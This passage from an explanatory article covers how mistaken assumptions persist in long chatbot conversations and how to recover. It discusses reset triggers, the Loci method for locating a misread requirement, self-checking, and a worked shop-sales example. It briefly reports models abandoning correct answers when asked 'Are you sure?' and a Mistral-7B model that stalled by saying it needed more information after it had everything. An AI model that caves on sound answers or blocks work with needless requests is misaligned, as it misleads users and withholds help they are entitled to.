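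A comparison on Llama-3.1-8B gives better evidence that timing matters, because it used the same system with different triggers. When the task was writing commands for apps, uncertainty-triggered resets raised accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for resets after every fifth shard and 4.5 for resets at random, even though they were the least frequent. On database queries, uncertainty-triggered resets gained 40 points, compared with 26 for the fixed schedule, but there were more than twice as many of them. Each task had only 50 questions.

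Each reset requires two extra calls to the model, and the rewrite can lose details. Llama had trouble rewriting large tables, and its score on captions fell slightly. The rewrite also leaves out everything the assistant contributed, and Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that this could remove important material from an open-ended discussion.

If the shop owner's model repeats "email fatigue" with confidence, it may never trigger a reset. In Şenol's record-keeping conversations, replies became more alike as accuracy collapsed. Even if a reset did occur, the model would rewrite the owner's messages, which also contain the phrase.

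### Summaries that mark guesses

A conversation can continue from a summary that separates what the user reported from what the model inferred, with each entry labeled, for example, "reported by the owner" or "suggested by the model, unchecked". Kwon found that some models disregarded a remark containing "probably", which suggests that such labels can affect later answers. But unlike the program behind Şenol's exact summaries, a model may label its own guess as a fact.

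Keeping the user's exact words beside the model's interpretation can help readers catch misreadings. Suppose a traveller says "Not before 6 p.m." and the model records "departs before 6 p.m." If the summary contains only the model's version, nobody reading it can find the mistake. Quoting the traveller as well takes a few more tokens and makes the mistake visible.

### Finding the message that went wrong

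The traveller example comes from Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026). *Where Did We Go Wrong?* presents Loci, a method meant to remove only the faulty step and keep the rest of the conversation. Loci needs a list of everything the user might want, such as all the flights between two cities, and each exchange rules out some of the options. Once the assistant has recorded the wrong departure time, the flight the traveller wants is no longer on the list, and every proposal will be wrong. When the traveller rejects a proposal, the assistant learns that it made a mistake but not where.

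Loci gives each recorded requirement i a score

c_i = Σ_x b(x) × [1 − ℓ_i(x)]

where ℓ_i(x) is 1 if flight x meets the requirement and 0 if it does not, and b(x) is the estimated probability that the traveller wants flight x. The score is therefore the probability that requirement i ruled out the right flight. To calculate b(x), Loci gives less weight to a flight the more recorded requirements it contradicts.

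Suppose the assistant has recorded "before 6 p.m.", "direct" and "under £200", and the traveller rejects the only flight that meets all three. Four flights remain. Two contradict only the time, one contradicts only the price, and one contradicts both. If each record is 90% reliable, each contradiction divides a flight's weight by 9, so the four flights have relative weights of 9, 9, 9 and 1. The scores are

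time: (9 + 9 + 1) / 28 = 68%

price: (9 + 1) / 28 = 36%

direct: 0%

The scores add up to more than 100% because the assistant may have recorded both the time and the price wrongly. Loci then takes the requirement with the highest score. It leaves the record unchanged if that score is low, asks the user to confirm the requirement if the score is in between, and deletes the requirement if the score is high.

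Morosini and colleagues tested this mainly on Twenty Questions, in which an assistant asks yes/no questions to identify something such as an animal or a food. In one version they planted misreadings. In another, Llama-3.1-8B played both the assistant and the user and made its own mistakes. They also planted errors in a game with 200 bird species and in requests for hotels, restaurants and attractions. The table gives the average number of further questions, checks and wrong guesses after the first failure.

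| Method | Twenty Questions, planted errors | Birds, planted errors | Twenty Questions, own errors | Hotels and similar, planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loci, choosing among the three actions | 10.0 | 20.5 | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Loci, always asking | 12.0 | 21.9 | 12.0 | 3.2 |
| Loci, always deleting | 30.2 | 217.0 | 11.1 | 2.1 |
| Asking about the latest record first | 13.8 | 25.8 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
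| Starting again | 63.8 | 428.4 | 41.8 | 3.2 |

Starting again took many interactions, partly because the assistant could misread the user again. In Twenty Questions with planted errors, restarting took 16 further interactions when the chance of a misreading was 10% per turn, and 122 when it was 50%. Loci took 6 and 15, respectively. But the hotel requests averaged only two or three exchanges, so restarting lost little and took only slightly more interactions than Loci.

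Loci's advantage in finding errors also depends on how many there are. When misreadings were rare, Loci and a simpler method that assumes a single error were about equally likely to pick a real misreading first. At the highest error rate, Loci's first choice was a real misreading 74.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the simpler method.

These tests suit the method well because the user wants one thing throughout, it is on a known list, and the user reliably confirms or corrects any record the assistant asks about. But the shop owner has no complete list of reasons why orders might fall, and may not learn for months that the email explanation is wrong. Morosini and colleagues suggest that a model could generate the list itself, provided it includes some possibilities that contradict its earlier interpretation.

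### "Check your earlier answer"

A user can simply ask the model to check its own work, but this gives the model no new facts and leaves the earlier reasoning in the input. The check helps only if the model is much less likely to confirm a wrong answer than a right one.

Suppose the owner thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right, which is odds of 3 to 1. If the model confirms 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, its confirmation changes the odds to

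3 × 0.9 / 0.8 = 3.4

or 77%. If it confirmed only 20% of its wrong answers, the odds would be 3 × 0.9 / 0.2 = 13.5, or 93%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a confirmation from a poor checker deserves so little weight.

Morosini and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B look for its own misreadings in the free-form games. The model was given the questions, answers, rejected guesses and candidates left after each exchange, and ranked its records by how likely they were to be wrong. The assistant then asked the user about them in that order. Recovery took an average of 21.2 interactions, compared with 12.5 when Loci chose the order. Random order took 21.9 in the main comparison, so the model's ranking was hardly better than chance. The researchers suggest that the misunderstanding behind the original error also affected the diagnosis. They did not test a larger model, which might do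 better.

Research has found that language models have difficulty correcting themselves without outside feedback, but can often fix an error when someone tells them where it is. The owner could therefore name the step and ask for evidence: "At turn 3 you suggested that customers may be tired of the emails. Which facts that I have given you support that?" Asking "Are you sure?" does neither, and He and colleagues found that it can make models abandon correct answers.

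### Solving the problem again

Another option is to have the model solve the problem again without seeing its first answer, and then compare the two answers. Li and colleagues did something similar when they replaced a model's earlier replies. This corrected some answers but made others wrong, so the second answer should not automatically replace the first.

If the two answers differ, the owner knows where to look for more evidence. If they agree, the owner learns less than they would if a second person agreed, because both answers come from the same model and may share a mistake from its training or depend on the same incomplete facts.

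The owner can also ask the question without the terms coined in the conversation, as in "Why did repeat orders fall?" If the question has to mention the explanation, the owner can write it out as "customers may be tired of the emails", which restores the hedge. The benefit of rewording is inferred from the studies of presuppositions and entrainment. Rewording should have more effect in a new conversation, because the input in the old one would still contain the coined phrase many times.

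### Training models to wait and to be consistent

Some early answers would do no harm if the model had waited for more information. Training can discourage waiting without anyone intending it. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and a request for more information earn 0, guessing can never lower the score. Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses w points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering is better than waiting only when

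p − w × (1 − p) > 0, or p > w / (1 + w)

With w = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With w = 3, that threshold rises to 75%.

This kind of reward can help only when the model can detect that something is missing. In the snowball problem, the numbers are obviously missing at turn 1. By turn 4, the model has an hourly rate and a target, and nothing suggests that the snowballs will melt. Waiting can also do harm. Şenol's Mistral-7B kept replying that it needed more information after it had everything. A shop owner will never have all the facts about why customers left, so a useful model has to give an answer and label it provisional.

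Morosini and colleagues cite several projects that train models to ask clarifying questions. They note that this training can prevent misunderstandings but does not address how to recover from one that appears several turns later.

Training for consistency addresses recovery more directly because it aims to reduce path dependence. Chen and colleagues' training with single-turn anchors is one version. A model that blamed the emails whatever the order of the facts would be consistent but could still be wrong, so the training must also check whether answers are right. It also needs pairs of conversations that contain the same evidence, which are easier to make from maths problems than from business advice.

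### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, lists misunderstanding the task as one of the main risks. To reduce this risk, the model should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. To limit the harm from factual and reasoning errors, it should express uncertainty and give users the information they need to decide for themselves.

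The document gives the model's own earlier messages "no authority", and says they should not influence how the model interprets higher-level principles. This rule is about whose instructions the model follows. "Customers are tired of the emails" is a claim, so the rule doesn't require the model to doubt it. The model should also lean towards treating earlier context as still relevant when it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, which may help old assumptions persist. That usually suits people who state a preference once and expect it to hold. But an owner who asks "Why did orders fall?" at turn 20, hoping for a fresh look, may get an answer that still assumes customers are tired of the emails.

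OpenAI says that in very long conversations, ChatGPT drops part of the history and prioritizes the newest and most relevant information. Users may not know that this has happened or which parts are still available to the model.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update to the document on 18 August 2026 that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. "Email fatigue" is an unsupported premise, since nobody knows yet whether it is true.

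Models do not always follow written norms. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These rates cover everything from safety to tone, so they are a poor guide to how often a model questions a premise.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* relies more on general values and judgement than on rules. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user", so Claude should tell the owner that nobody has checked the email explanation. But Anthropic also rejects help that is "watered-down" or hedges everything, so Claude should not attach a warning to every sentence about the mailing schedule.

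Anthropic says it has few strict rules partly because training a model on even a narrow behaviour can have broad effects. For example, a model taught to always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics, even when this is not in the person's interest, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping. A rule that required a model to question every premise could similarly teach it to raise doubts to protect itself.

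### Repairing the email case

At turn 20, the owner could sort the contents of the conversation before asking anything else. Suppose the owner has also said the shop will not offer discounts.

| Kind | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Repeat orders fell in March | Sales figures |
| Fact | Delivery times doubled in March | Courier's records |
| Guess | Customers are tired of the emails | The model's suggestion at turn 3 |
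| Guess | This is why orders fell | Assumed by turn 8 |
| Guess | Fewer emails will bring customers back | The mailing plan |
| Agreed term | A "repeat order" is a second purchase within 90 days | The owner's choice |
| Preference | No discounts | The owner |

"Email fatigue" belongs with the guesses, even though it looks like an agreed term, because using it means accepting the first two guesses. The owner should fill in the sources from the shop's records where possible, because a model that makes the list from the conversation may include its own guess among the facts.

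The owner then opens a new conversation, pastes in the facts, the definition and the preference, and asks, "What could explain these facts? For each explanation, what would you expect to find in the shop's records?" Leaving out the guesses at this stage gives other explanations a chance. A useful reply might include these:

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Slow deliveries | Customers whose parcels were late order again less often |
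| Too many emails | Orders fall more among customers who receive the emails |
| A seasonal dip | Orders also fell last March |
| A price rise | Orders fall most for the products that became dearer |

Next, the owner brings back the email explanation and compares it with the others on the same records. Suppose last March was normal and prices have not changed. The owner divides customers into four groups and finds the following shares ordering again:

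| | Parcel on time | Parcel late |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the emails | 31% | 15% |
| Does not receive the emails | 30% | 16% |

Late parcels are associated with a drop of 14 to 16 points, while the emails make a difference of only 1 point in either direction. These figures are much better evidence than the phrases "email fatigue" and "the courier problem". They aren't conclusive, because late parcels may have gone mostly to remote areas where people always ordered less. The owner can check that by comparing orders from the same areas before March.

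If the records had shown the opposite, the owner would return to the mailing plan with a good reason for it. Either way, the owner keeps the definition of a repeat order and the decision against discounts after the restart.

### What reopening costs

A new conversation loses whatever the brief omits. People often state a preference in passing and forget that they did, so the owner may not notice that the brief left out their dislike of discounts until the model proposes a plan full of them. The model may also repeat work or propose something the owner has already tried. Keeping the old conversation open lets the owner look up the missing details.

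Morosini and colleagues' results show that the right remedy depends heavily on how hard it is to recover lost information. For hotel requests, deleting a suspect requirement without checking was the most efficient policy, because the assistant could ask for the price range again in one question. In the bird game, where deleted information was harder to recover and new errors kept occurring, the same policy took about ten times as many interactions as Loci's mixed policy.

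A review can also overturn something sound. Let p be the chance that a conclusion is wrong, d the chance that a review would reveal this, and L the loss it would prevent. Let C be the cost of the review, f the chance that it overturns a right conclusion, and M the cost of that mistake. Reopening is worthwhile when

p × d × L > C + (1 − p) × f × M

Suppose the email explanation has a 40% chance of being wrong, a review has a 50% chance of showing it, and following a wrong explanation would cost the shop £3,000. The expected benefit of a review is £600. If the review takes £60 of the owner's time and has a 10% chance of discarding the explanation when it is right, at a cost of £500, its expected cost is £90, so the review is worth doing. With the same probabilities, reviewing a subject line that could lose the shop £50 has an expected benefit of £10, which is less than the £60 of the owner's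 time.

The same calculation is also an argument against reopening everything. If each review has a 2% chance of overturning a sound conclusion, fifty reviews have a 64% chance of doing so at least once. New evidence about the cause, such as the delivery times at turn 20, is a better reason for a review than another turn having passed. Another good reason is a decision that would be expensive to reverse, such as signing a year's contract with a marketing agency to reduce the email fatigue.
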